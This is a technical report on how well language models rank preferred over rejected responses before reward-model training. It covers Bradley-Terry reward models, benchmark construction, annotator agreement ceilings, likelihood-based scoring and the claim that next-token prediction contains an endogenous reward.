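# How well language models rank responses before any reward-model training

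## The question, and how preference discrimination is measured

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response's quality. To train a chat assistant, developers score its responses with the reward model and use an optimizer to shift the assistant toward responses that score well. Almost every reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which developers then fine-tune on comparisons in which a person (or sometimes another model) marked one response as better than another. This report examines how well that language model can already separate better responses from worse ones before the fine-tuning.

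### From next-token prediction to a reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Pretraining adjusts the network to assign high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large text corpus. A model with only this training is a base model. The objective includes no measure of quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called it misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

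Their remedy for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, set a pattern that many developers have followed. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a preference label that marks one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

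To turn a language model into a reward model, engineers remove its last layer, which converts the network's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and substitute a linear layer with a single output. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with GPT-2. The new layer, usually called the head, starts with random weights. Training then fits the whole network to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

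$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean 50%. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The training loss is the average, over all pairs, of how surprising the labels are under this formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

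The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes nothing. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that training therefore does not fix a common scale across prompts. In principle, a reward model ranks responses within a prompt, so ranking is the natural thing to test in the language model it is built on.

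### What did the labels contribute?

An untrained reward model should rank pairs at about chance, because its head starts out random. Anything the system knows about quality at that point is in the language model and has to be measured another way, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the two responses or by asking the model in words. Hasanaliyev and colleagues explain that reward models usually start from a pretrained model because any useful score requires semantic understanding, which a pretrained model already has. But ranking responses takes more than understanding them. If a model without preference training already ranks most pairs the way people do, it is unclear what the preference labels contribute.

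Preference labels may build a concept of a good response that the language model did not have (the creation account), or they may pick out a concept that the model already represents among many others (the selection account).

The answer matters financially as well as theoretically. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) required thousands of hours of labelers' time to build a training set for a single task, summarizing Reddit posts.

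### The ladder of label exposure

"Before any reward-model training" covers models with very different training histories. At one end are GPT-2 and GPT-3, base models whose training data predates the spread of chatbot transcripts online. They had seen few examples of an assistant answering a user and hardly any discussion of which answers users liked.

Recent base models have the same training objective as earlier ones but different training data. Their corpora may contain conversations with assistants, complaints about them, and even preference data as plain text. For example, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on a public code-hosting site. Developers rarely publish the full corpus, so outsiders usually cannot rule out that a model was trained on such text.

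Models tuned only on demonstrations are further up. They have learned to imitate good answers without seeing any comparisons, but preference information can still reach them indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, chose their final demonstration-tuned model by its score under their reward model.

The released models with "instruct" or "chat" in their names are at the top, and most of them have also had preference training. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful to researchers partly because the institute released versions from both stages, one after training on demonstrations and one after preference training.

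Pooling results across these groups would spoil the inference, because an instruct model's skill at ranking pairs may come from the very labels whose contribution is in question. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, scored four sizes of the Qwen2.5 family and found that the instruct version agreed with the labels more often than the base version at every size, though the difference was within the error at the two smallest sizes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built reward models on Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share a base model but differ in their later training. They concluded that abilities gained in this intermediate training appear to carry over to the finished reward model. A report that "the language model" could already rank responses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was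 tested.

### Ranking accuracy and its ceiling

The common yardstick is ranking accuracy. Take $N$ preference pairs and any score $s(x,y)$ that the model supplies, and count how often the chosen response comes out on top:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i,y_i^{\text{chosen}})>s(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

Random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Li treats the result as an estimate of the probability of agreement on a new pair drawn from the same source, and stresses that it describes a model together with a scoring rule and a kind of pair. The same model may order the same pairs differently under a different scoring rule.

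A model usually can't score 100% when the labels record people's preferences, because people disagree. The table gives agreement rates from the projects already named and from two more benchmarks. *RMB* (2024) used students as annotators, and *HREF* (2024) had four annotators for each pair and allowed ties.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
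| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labelers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group of labelers with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *RMB* | annotators, on helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | annotators, on harmlessness | 86% |
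| *HREF* | each annotator against the others | 67% |

When raters agree with each other 73% of the time, the ceiling on a score's accuracy can be higher than 73%. Suppose that raters judge independently and that a perfect score always picks the response most raters would pick. If all the disagreement comes from pairs that are coin flips, and everyone agrees on the rest, this score matches a single rater's label 73% of the time. If instead every pair is equally ambiguous, each rater sides with the majority 84% of the time (since $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx 0.73$), so the ceiling is 84%. Real data should lie somewhere between. In practice, trained models have tended to land near the bottom of such ranges. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their training labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labelers agreed with each other, and 69.6% of the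 time for labelers whose choices they had not seen. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for two of the older test sets, the Anthropic one and the summarization one, between 60 and 70%.

The ceiling also depends on how difficult the pairs are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers on the summarization project agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from one trained model, and about 80% when choosing between a sample from a weaker model and a summary written by a person. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be near the ceiling on one set of pairs and poor on another. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. This increase suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversight or haste, and comparatively little from settled differences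 in taste.

### Where the pairs come from

Four datasets supply many of the pairs in this literature, and their makers built them in quite different ways.

HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose between two replies, from the same model or from two different ones. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply is labeled as preferred for training. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. They did not expect workers to check facts, and they noticed that workers often favored replies containing web links that did not work, so the labels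 record what people liked on a quick reading.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections, and Lambert and colleagues wanted each pair to have a verifiable reason for its label. Much of the Chat section compares responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. Other Chat pairs come from MT-Bench, an earlier test of chatbots, and compare answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. The Chat Hard section contains pairs of MT-Bench answers with similar ratings, as well as adversarial pairs in which the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different question. The Safety section compares refusals with harmful compliance, and helpful replies with needless refusals. The Reasoning section compares correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems with wrong model-generated answers.

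RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, with one chosen response and three rejected ones. A small section on questions with several right answers uses different rules. The chosen response must score higher than all three others, so chance is 25%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower here than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from requiring three wins instead of one. A scoring method that wins 90% of single comparisons would win three independent ones only 73% of the time. The three comparisons here are not independent because they share a chosen response, but requiring all three wins still lowers scores. Percentages from the two benchmarks should therefore not be compared directly.

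*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest in removing superficial cues to the correct response. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement but is otherwise identical. A reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. The benchmark includes each response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy compares responses in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers comparisons where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers those where the wrong response does. Even a leading reward model of the time scored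 only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from chance.

Pairs with a wide gap in quality are easy to rank because the two responses differ in many ways at once. Responses from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and a small early one differ in accuracy, length, fluency, layout and tone, so a score that tracks any of these will get most of the pairs right. Of the top twenty open models on Lambert and colleagues' first leaderboard, eighteen scored above 90% on Chat, but the same twenty ranged from 47% to 77% on Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues object to pairing strong models with weak ones because a reward model can succeed by recognizing the typical style of powerful models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when developers used the models to train an assistant.

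This concern is even greater for language models without reward-model training, because pretraining directly teaches fluency and typical formatting. A base model could therefore do well on wide-gap pairs without any ability to judge which answer is better. Its accuracy on pairs matched for style and source is much better evidence of that ability.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a finite sample, and small differences between scores may be luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple guarantee. For $K$ independent pairs, the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat{A}$ misses the true value $A$ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

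$$P\big(|\hat{A}-A|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2K\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for $K$ gives $K=\ln(40)/(2\epsilon^2)$. A margin of 5 points ($\epsilon=0.05$) requires about 738 pairs. Li ran the Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, more than the benchmark's standard 2,985. For 5,120 pairs, the bound gives a margin of 1.9 points, which is conservative, since resampling the same data gave margins of 1.2 to 1.3 points.

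The margin of error is larger for subsets. It is about 7 points for RewardBench's Chat section, which has 358 pairs, and 26 points for the subset of 28 pairs that compare an MT-Bench answer rated 10 with one rated 1.

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically yields about four comparisons that share a history. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from a single ranking were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made their reward model overfit in a single pass. RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. Treating them as independent would give a margin of 1.2 points, while averaging the nine outcomes for each prompt and counting prompts instead gives 3.7 points.

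## Ranking responses by how likely the model finds them

The simplest way to rank two responses with a language model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The model processes the prompt followed by one response and assigns a probability to each token of that response. Combining these probabilities gives each response a score, and the one with the higher score ranks first. The method needs no extra layer and no training beyond pretraining, so it works on a base model as well as on a finished assistant.

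### From token probabilities to a score

For a response of a few hundred tokens, the product of the token probabilities is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs add logarithms instead:

$$s_{\text{raw}}(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This is the raw log-likelihood. No probability exceeds 1, so each logarithm is zero or negative, and an extra token can only lower the sum or leave it where it was. Long responses therefore start at a disadvantage. The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalized log-likelihood:

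$$s_{\text{norm}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The exponential of a response's average token log-probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Li points out that pretraining minimizes the negative of this average log-probability.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" and the model assigns the following (invented) log-probabilities to two responses.

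| Response | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It just does." | −1.2, −2.6, −1.0, −0.4 | −5.2 | 4 | −1.30 |
| "Yeast feeds on sugar and releases gas." | −2.3, −2.0, −0.1, −0.7, −0.6, −1.1, −0.8, −0.4 | −8.0 | 8 | −1.00 |

The raw score ranks the empty answer first. The model assigns it about 16 times the probability of the informative answer ($e^{2.8}\approx 16$), mostly because it is only four tokens long. The normalized score reverses the ranking, since the informative answer has a typical token probability of 0.37, against 0.27 for the empty one. Most raters would also prefer the informative answer.

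Normalizing, however, favors responses with long predictable stretches. Suppose the second response contains its sentence twice. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the eight extra tokens might each lower the sum by only 0.1. The raw score, which favors short responses, falls to −8.8, but the average rises to −0.55, and the repetitive version now ranks above both of the others.

Neither version is clearly the right one. The raw score determines how often the model would produce each response when generating text. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report accuracy for both versions, but they point out that there is no clear way to sample from the normalized one, so they doubt that its accuracy means much in practice. Their doubt matters most for predicting what a model will write. A score can still show whether a model's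 probabilities contain information about quality, even if it doesn't correspond to any way of generating text.

A third option is to compare only candidates with the same number of tokens, so that summed and average log-likelihood always produce the same order. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with short answers such as "16-bit", which it compares by summed log-likelihood. This works for multiple-choice questions, but two full responses to an open question rarely have the same length, and cutting one down would change its quality.

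Length also matters because it correlates with the labels. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chosen response was usually the longer one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its own analysis of preference data as consistent but modest. Whatever the size of the length bias, the raw score favors shorter responses, while the labels favor longer ones.

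### Older base models

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and scored them with 14 open models. Their paper dates from May 2024 and some of the models are much older, so the results describe a past generation of models. The table shows the base models GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia 2.8B, Meta's Llama 2 7B, and Mistral 7B. Each cell gives normalized accuracy, then raw accuracy.

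| Model | HH-RLHF, test set | Synthetic GPT-J pairs | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.9% / 46.0% | 81.5% / 65.9% | 50.2% / 40.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.0% / 46.4% | 90.3% / 69.5% | 50.2% / 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1% / 46.3% | 93.6% / 77.9% | 53.0% / 42.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% / 45.8% | 93.5% / 77.4% | 53.2% / 40.6% |

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, the normalized accuracies are indistinguishable from guessing. Random guessing on 1,000 pairs scores between 46.9% and 53.1% in 95% of trials, and all four figures fall inside that range. On 1,000 pairs from the training part of the same dataset, the four models scored between 52.7% and 54.4%, with three of them just above the range. If normalized likelihood carries any information about these labels, it improves accuracy over guessing by a few percentage points at most.

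Raw accuracy is between 45.5% and 46.7% for all 14 models, including the ones with preference training. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B differ greatly in capability, so their near-identical results suggest that some property of the pairs, rather than of the models, determines most of these comparisons. Length is the obvious candidate. The pattern is stronger on the Stanford Human Preferences test set, where raw accuracy is between 23.1% and 24.8% for every model. This dataset consists of pairs of Reddit comments, and the chosen comment is the one that collected more upvotes despite appearing later. If the raw score always favored the shorter comment, these accuracies would mean that the chosen comment was the shorter one in about a quarter of the pairs.

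Normalizing raises the scores on the Reddit test set, but the four base models still reach only 40.6% to 44.9%, well below chance. The same models score 56.9% to 58.1% on the training set. This difference of 13 to 16 points between two parts of one dataset, with the same model and scoring rule, is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage in this literature.

The synthetic GPT-J pairs are the exception. Models wrote both responses in each pair, and even GPT-2 ranks 81.5% of the pairs correctly. The rejected responses probably differ from the chosen ones in some way that a weak language model can detect, such as fluency or relevance to the prompt. GPT-2 is unlikely to have been judging the answers themselves, because it could not have answered most such questions well.

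AlpacaFarm is closer to HH-RLHF. Its validation set draws on several collections of user queries, and several people voted on each pair. On the pairs that weren't ties, the base models score 50% to 53% with normalization and 40% to 42% without it.

On UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, the four base models score between 2.1% and 2.7% with normalization. Each prompt has four responses, and Chen and colleagues count a success only if the model puts all four in exactly the labeled order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so chance is about 4.2%. The models fall below that, but this scoring treats a swap of two nearly equal responses as a complete failure, and the scores can't be converted into pairwise accuracies. The StackExchange scores, around 30%, use the same rule and don't have a 50% baseline either.

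The researchers also fine-tuned several base models on the chosen responses alone and saw no significant improvement in ranking accuracy. The result didn't surprise them, because such training shows the model good responses but not how the rejected ones compare. Full preference training improved the likelihood rankings little more, and Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why direct preference optimization, a common method, seldom reverses a wrong ranking.

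### Qwen2.5 on RewardBench

A more recent measurement better shows how well likelihood can rank responses. In May 2026, Li applied the length-normalized score to 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, using base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Li first gave all the models plain prompts, then repeated the measurement with Qwen's chat template, which wraps the prompt in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

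| Size | Base, plain prompt | Instruct, plain prompt | Base, chat template | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

All of these accuracies are far above chance, and the sampling error is under 2 points. Accuracy rises by 11 points from the smallest base model to the largest. The preferences also get stronger, with the average margin rising from 0.09 for the 0.5B base model to 0.20 for the 7B one. The margin, Li's second statistic, is the normalized log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A margin of 0.20 means the typical token probability is about 22% higher in the chosen response.

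The base columns best show how well a model ranks responses before reward-model training, since preference labels may account for some of the 7B instruct model's extra 4.5 points. The template barely changes the base models' accuracy, but it adds 5 points for the 3B instruct model and nearly doubles the 7B instruct model's average margin. Estimates of the effect of instruction tuning could therefore differ considerably depending on the prompt format.

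Agreement also varies widely between kinds of pairs. It tends to be high on code and lower on the adversarial, refusal and safety subsets, so a model's overall percentage depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains.

This evidence comes from a single-author paper that tested one model family on one benchmark, and Li acknowledges these limits. Other evidence that accuracy rises with model size is weak. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The larger model had higher normalized accuracy on the GPT-J pairs (90.3% versus 88.0%) but not on the HH-RLHF test set (51.0% versus 51.2%).

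Neither study follows a single model through pretraining. Li suggests tracking the statistic across checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model, during fine-tuning and preference training. Doing the same during pretraining would show whether the accuracy grows steadily with the amount of text the model has seen or appears late, perhaps along with knowledge of particular subjects. EleutherAI published intermediate checkpoints for Pythia, so the experiment would not require training new models.

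### Why the results differ

Llama 2 7B scored 52.1% on HH-RLHF, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a fourteenth as many parameters, scored 61.5% on RewardBench. Model size therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, though it clearly matters within the Qwen2.5 family. Both figures are length-normalized, so normalization can't explain the gap either.

The best-supported explanation is how the pairs were built. With the same scoring method, Llama 2 7B gets 52% on HH-RLHF and 94% on the GPT-J pairs. Li's differences between subsets also support this explanation. The two replies in an HH-RLHF pair often come from closely related models and tend to be similar in style and fluency, while the replies in many RewardBench pairs differ widely in quality.

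Noise in the labels must also account for part of the gap, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that a score identifies the truly better response with probability $a$, that the label is right with probability $q$, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The measured accuracy is then

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data at 60 to 70%, which can serve as $q$. A scorer with $a=0.726$, the figure for the Qwen2.5 7B base model, would then have a measured accuracy of only 55% to 59% on that data. The older models scored even lower, so noise alone doesn't explain the whole gap.

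Residual length bias and differences in training data are two other plausible but untested explanations. A model usually predicts the later tokens of a response better than the first few because it has more context, and this raises the average for longer responses. If the chosen responses in RewardBench are longer, the normalized score ranks some pairs correctly because of length rather than quality. Li gives no breakdown by length. Qwen2.5 is also newer than Llama 2 and Pythia, and its training text may include many more conversations with AI assistants, which could lead it to assign higher probability to a good assistant's answer. Running the older models on RewardBench and Qwen2.5 on HH-RLHF would largely separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the models. Adding the style-controlled pairs of RM-Bench would help control for length and formatting.

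### Using the size of the gap to choose training pairs

Likelihoods can be useful to someone training on preferences even when they don't reveal which response is better. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, use them to decide which labeled pairs are worth training on. They start from a reference model, here a base model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and keep a pair only if

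$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|\ge\delta$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $|y|$ the number of tokens. Because of the absolute value, it makes no difference which response the model considers likelier. A threshold of $\delta=1$ requires the typical token probabilities of the two responses to differ by a factor of at least $e$, or about 2.7.

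The researchers examined what the filter selects using UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each response. They define the clarity of a pair as the absolute difference between its two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as the reference model, average clarity rose as they raised the threshold. Pairs with a large gap in likelihood thus tended to have a large gap in GPT-4 scores, even though the reference model often assigned the higher likelihood to the wrong response.

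They then ran direct preference optimization on the filtered data and had GPT-4 grade the resulting models on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. Mistral 7B improved from 6.96 with all the data to 7.13 with 70% of it, but stricter thresholds brought almost no gain. Of the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, versions 3 and 3.1, one improved by 0.40 with 31% of the data and the other by 0.14 with 57%. Most of the benefit was in coding, math and reasoning, where the gains ranged from 0.4 to 0.98.

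The differences are small, the best threshold varied from model to model, and the researchers themselves describe the benchmark as having problems with consistency and bias. They compare the filtered sets with the full dataset but not with random subsets of the same size, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. The link with clarity is the more reliable finding, and it fits the older accuracy figures well. A large likelihood gap can indicate that two responses are very different, but knowing which response is more likely helps much less in judging which one is better.

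### Typicality and quality

The main objection to ranking responses by likelihood is that it measures how typical a response is of the model's training text, and typical text isn't necessarily good. Li, whose own statistic has this problem, acknowledges that word frequency, style, length, formatting and tokenization can make a response more likely without making it more useful or correct. The problem comes from the training objective. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* explains, maximizing likelihood makes no distinction between an important error, such as an invented fact, and an unimportant one, such as choosing a different synonym. Writing "commence" where most people would write "start" might lower a response's log-probability by 4, while giving the wrong year for an event might lower it by only 2, so a ranking by likelihood would penalize the harmless choice more.

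If likelihood measured only typicality, it should fail when both responses are equally fluent and succeed when one is clumsy. The results on HH-RLHF and the GPT-J pairs fit this closely, as does an older result from the summarization project. When the team compared samples from models already trained on human feedback, log-probability under their demonstration-tuned models agreed with the labelers at most 50% of the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. The summaries were all short, which limited the effect of length. Using a larger demonstration-tuned model didn't reliably improve agreement.

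Other evidence suggests that the objection goes too far. The same team got better summaries by always taking the most probable next token than by sampling at random, so within some range, more probable text was better. They note that search methods that favor high-probability sequences even more strongly can also improve quality, but may produce repetition. Accuracy on RewardBench rises steadily with model size, which suggests that the rankings reflect more than a crude sense of fluency, since that should not need 7 billion parameters. When a buggy program differs from the correct one in only a few tokens, the two have nearly the same style and length, so the comparison depends on whether the model assigns high probability to the right tokens in those places. Programmers publish more working code than broken code, so for a model that has learned what a program is meant to do, the correct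 version is also the typical one.

This suggests that typicality goes with quality for some kinds of response but not others. Which continuations a strong model finds likely depends on the prompt, and where most of the relevant text is correct, a correct answer should be likely. Whether an assistant should refuse a request, however, is a matter of policy, and general web text contains little evidence of what a particular developer or rater would want. This would roughly explain the low agreement on the refusal and safety subsets, although nobody has tested it directly. Some theorists make a stronger claim, that next-token training recovers a reward function from human writing, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behavior.

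The objection also assumes that the labels themselves record quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that annotators systematically favor familiar text and reports finding this bias in preference datasets. Analytics Vidhya, a data-science website, summarizes the argument with the formula

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward implied by the annotators' choices, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the actual quality of the response, and $\alpha$ is the weight they give to familiarity. By its account, the researchers examined nearly 7,000 pairs from a dataset called HelpSteer and found that annotators preferred the more typical answer about 17 to 19% more often even when both were equally correct. If $\alpha$ is positive, a score that tracked typicality and nothing else would still agree with raters more than half the time. An accuracy somewhat above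 50% would then be weak evidence that a model can recognize quality. The near-chance results on HH-RLHF suggest that the effect is small in that dataset or that something else cancels it out.

A low accuracy is weak evidence that a model can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.0% on the HH-RLHF test set for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been through extensive preference training, and 52.1% for the base model. Meta's training had plainly changed which responses the model produced, but comparing likelihoods on these pairs doesn't show the change. A base model could likewise represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one and still score 50% by this method, because the probability of a response also depends on its wording, length and subject, which can easily outweigh whatever the model has learned about quality.

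## The claim that next-token prediction already contains a reward function

If people mostly write what serves their purposes, a model that has learned which text is typical has also learned something about those purposes. This gives some reason to rank responses by likelihood, which otherwise looks weak because likelihood measures how typical a text is. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical argument. They conclude that any language model trained on next-token prediction contains a general-purpose reward model, which a developer can extract without further training. They call it the endogenous reward and expect it to make the separate reward-modeling stage obsolete, along with collecting preference labels for that stage.

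### From logits to a reward

The argument treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_h$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. Each token earns the writer a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$. Reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that earns the most reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behavior.

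The version that Li and colleagues use also gives the writer a bonus for varied choices, with a weight $\alpha$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward, including future bonuses, that a writer can expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally. The best policy under these rules chooses tokens with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

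A language model computes its token probabilities with the same formula, usually with $\alpha=1$. It produces a raw score called a logit, $f(s,a)$, for every token in the vocabulary, and the formula converts these logits into probabilities. One can therefore read the logits as a $Q$-function, as if the model chose tokens to pursue some reward.

The resemblance alone would prove little, since any set of probabilities can take this form. Li and colleagues show that the two training objectives also coincide. They start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that looks for a reward under which the observed behavior does as well as possible compared with the best achievable behavior. After they rewrite the reward in terms of $Q$ and cancel terms, the objective for $n$ texts becomes

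$$\max_Q\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[Q(s_h^i,a_h^i)-\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s_h^i,a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens. The expression in brackets is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the token that the writer actually chose. Maximizing it is next-token prediction, so the logits of a fully trained model also solve the inverse problem for the same text.

The last step recovers the reward from $Q$. Define the value of a state as $V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}e^{f(s,a)/\alpha}$. Because $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracting that value leaves the reward. This subtraction is called the inverse soft Bellman operator:

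$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

Each token's reward is $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the language model $\hat\pi$, plus the drop in value from one state to the next.

### The total is the raw log-likelihood

When the per-token rewards are added up, almost all the value terms cancel, because each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Counting the value after the last token as zero, the total for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

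$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(s_1)$$

The first state $s_1$ is the prompt, so $V(s_1)$ is the same for every response to it. The endogenous reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as the unnormalized log-likelihood does.

In the invented bread example, the endogenous reward with $\alpha=1$ is 2.8 higher for "It just does." than for the informative answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference implies a 94% chance that a rater would prefer the short answer. The derivation reinterprets the raw score but doesn't correct its bias toward short responses, and on HH-RLHF that score did slightly worse than guessing.

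### What the theory assumes about writers

The theorems compare the endogenous reward with an unknown true reward $r^\star$. They assume that the people who wrote the training text behave optimally for $r^\star$, apart from the variation the bonus allows. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) restates this condition as a requirement that expert demonstrations be near-optimal.

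The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Any probability distribution over text is optimal for some reward, since a writer rewarded with $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for each token will do best by writing according to $\pi$. The same proof would therefore show that a model trained only on spam has an endogenous reward too. The proof recovers a reward that explains the text, but whether a user would want an assistant to pursue that reward depends on who wrote the text and why. A web corpus includes advertisements, quarrels, fiction and mistakes, written by people with no common goal. The assumption is more plausible for the demonstrations used in instruction tuning, a stage for which the survey describes a similar equivalence.

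Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee for ranking is weak. Let $\pi_E$ be the distribution of the human writers, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ and $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ over all states and tokens. The first theorem bounds the gap between the two rewards' predictions of which response wins:

$$\big|P_{r^\star}(y_1\succ y_2)-P_{\hat r}(y_1\succ y_2)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha H\varepsilon}{2}$$

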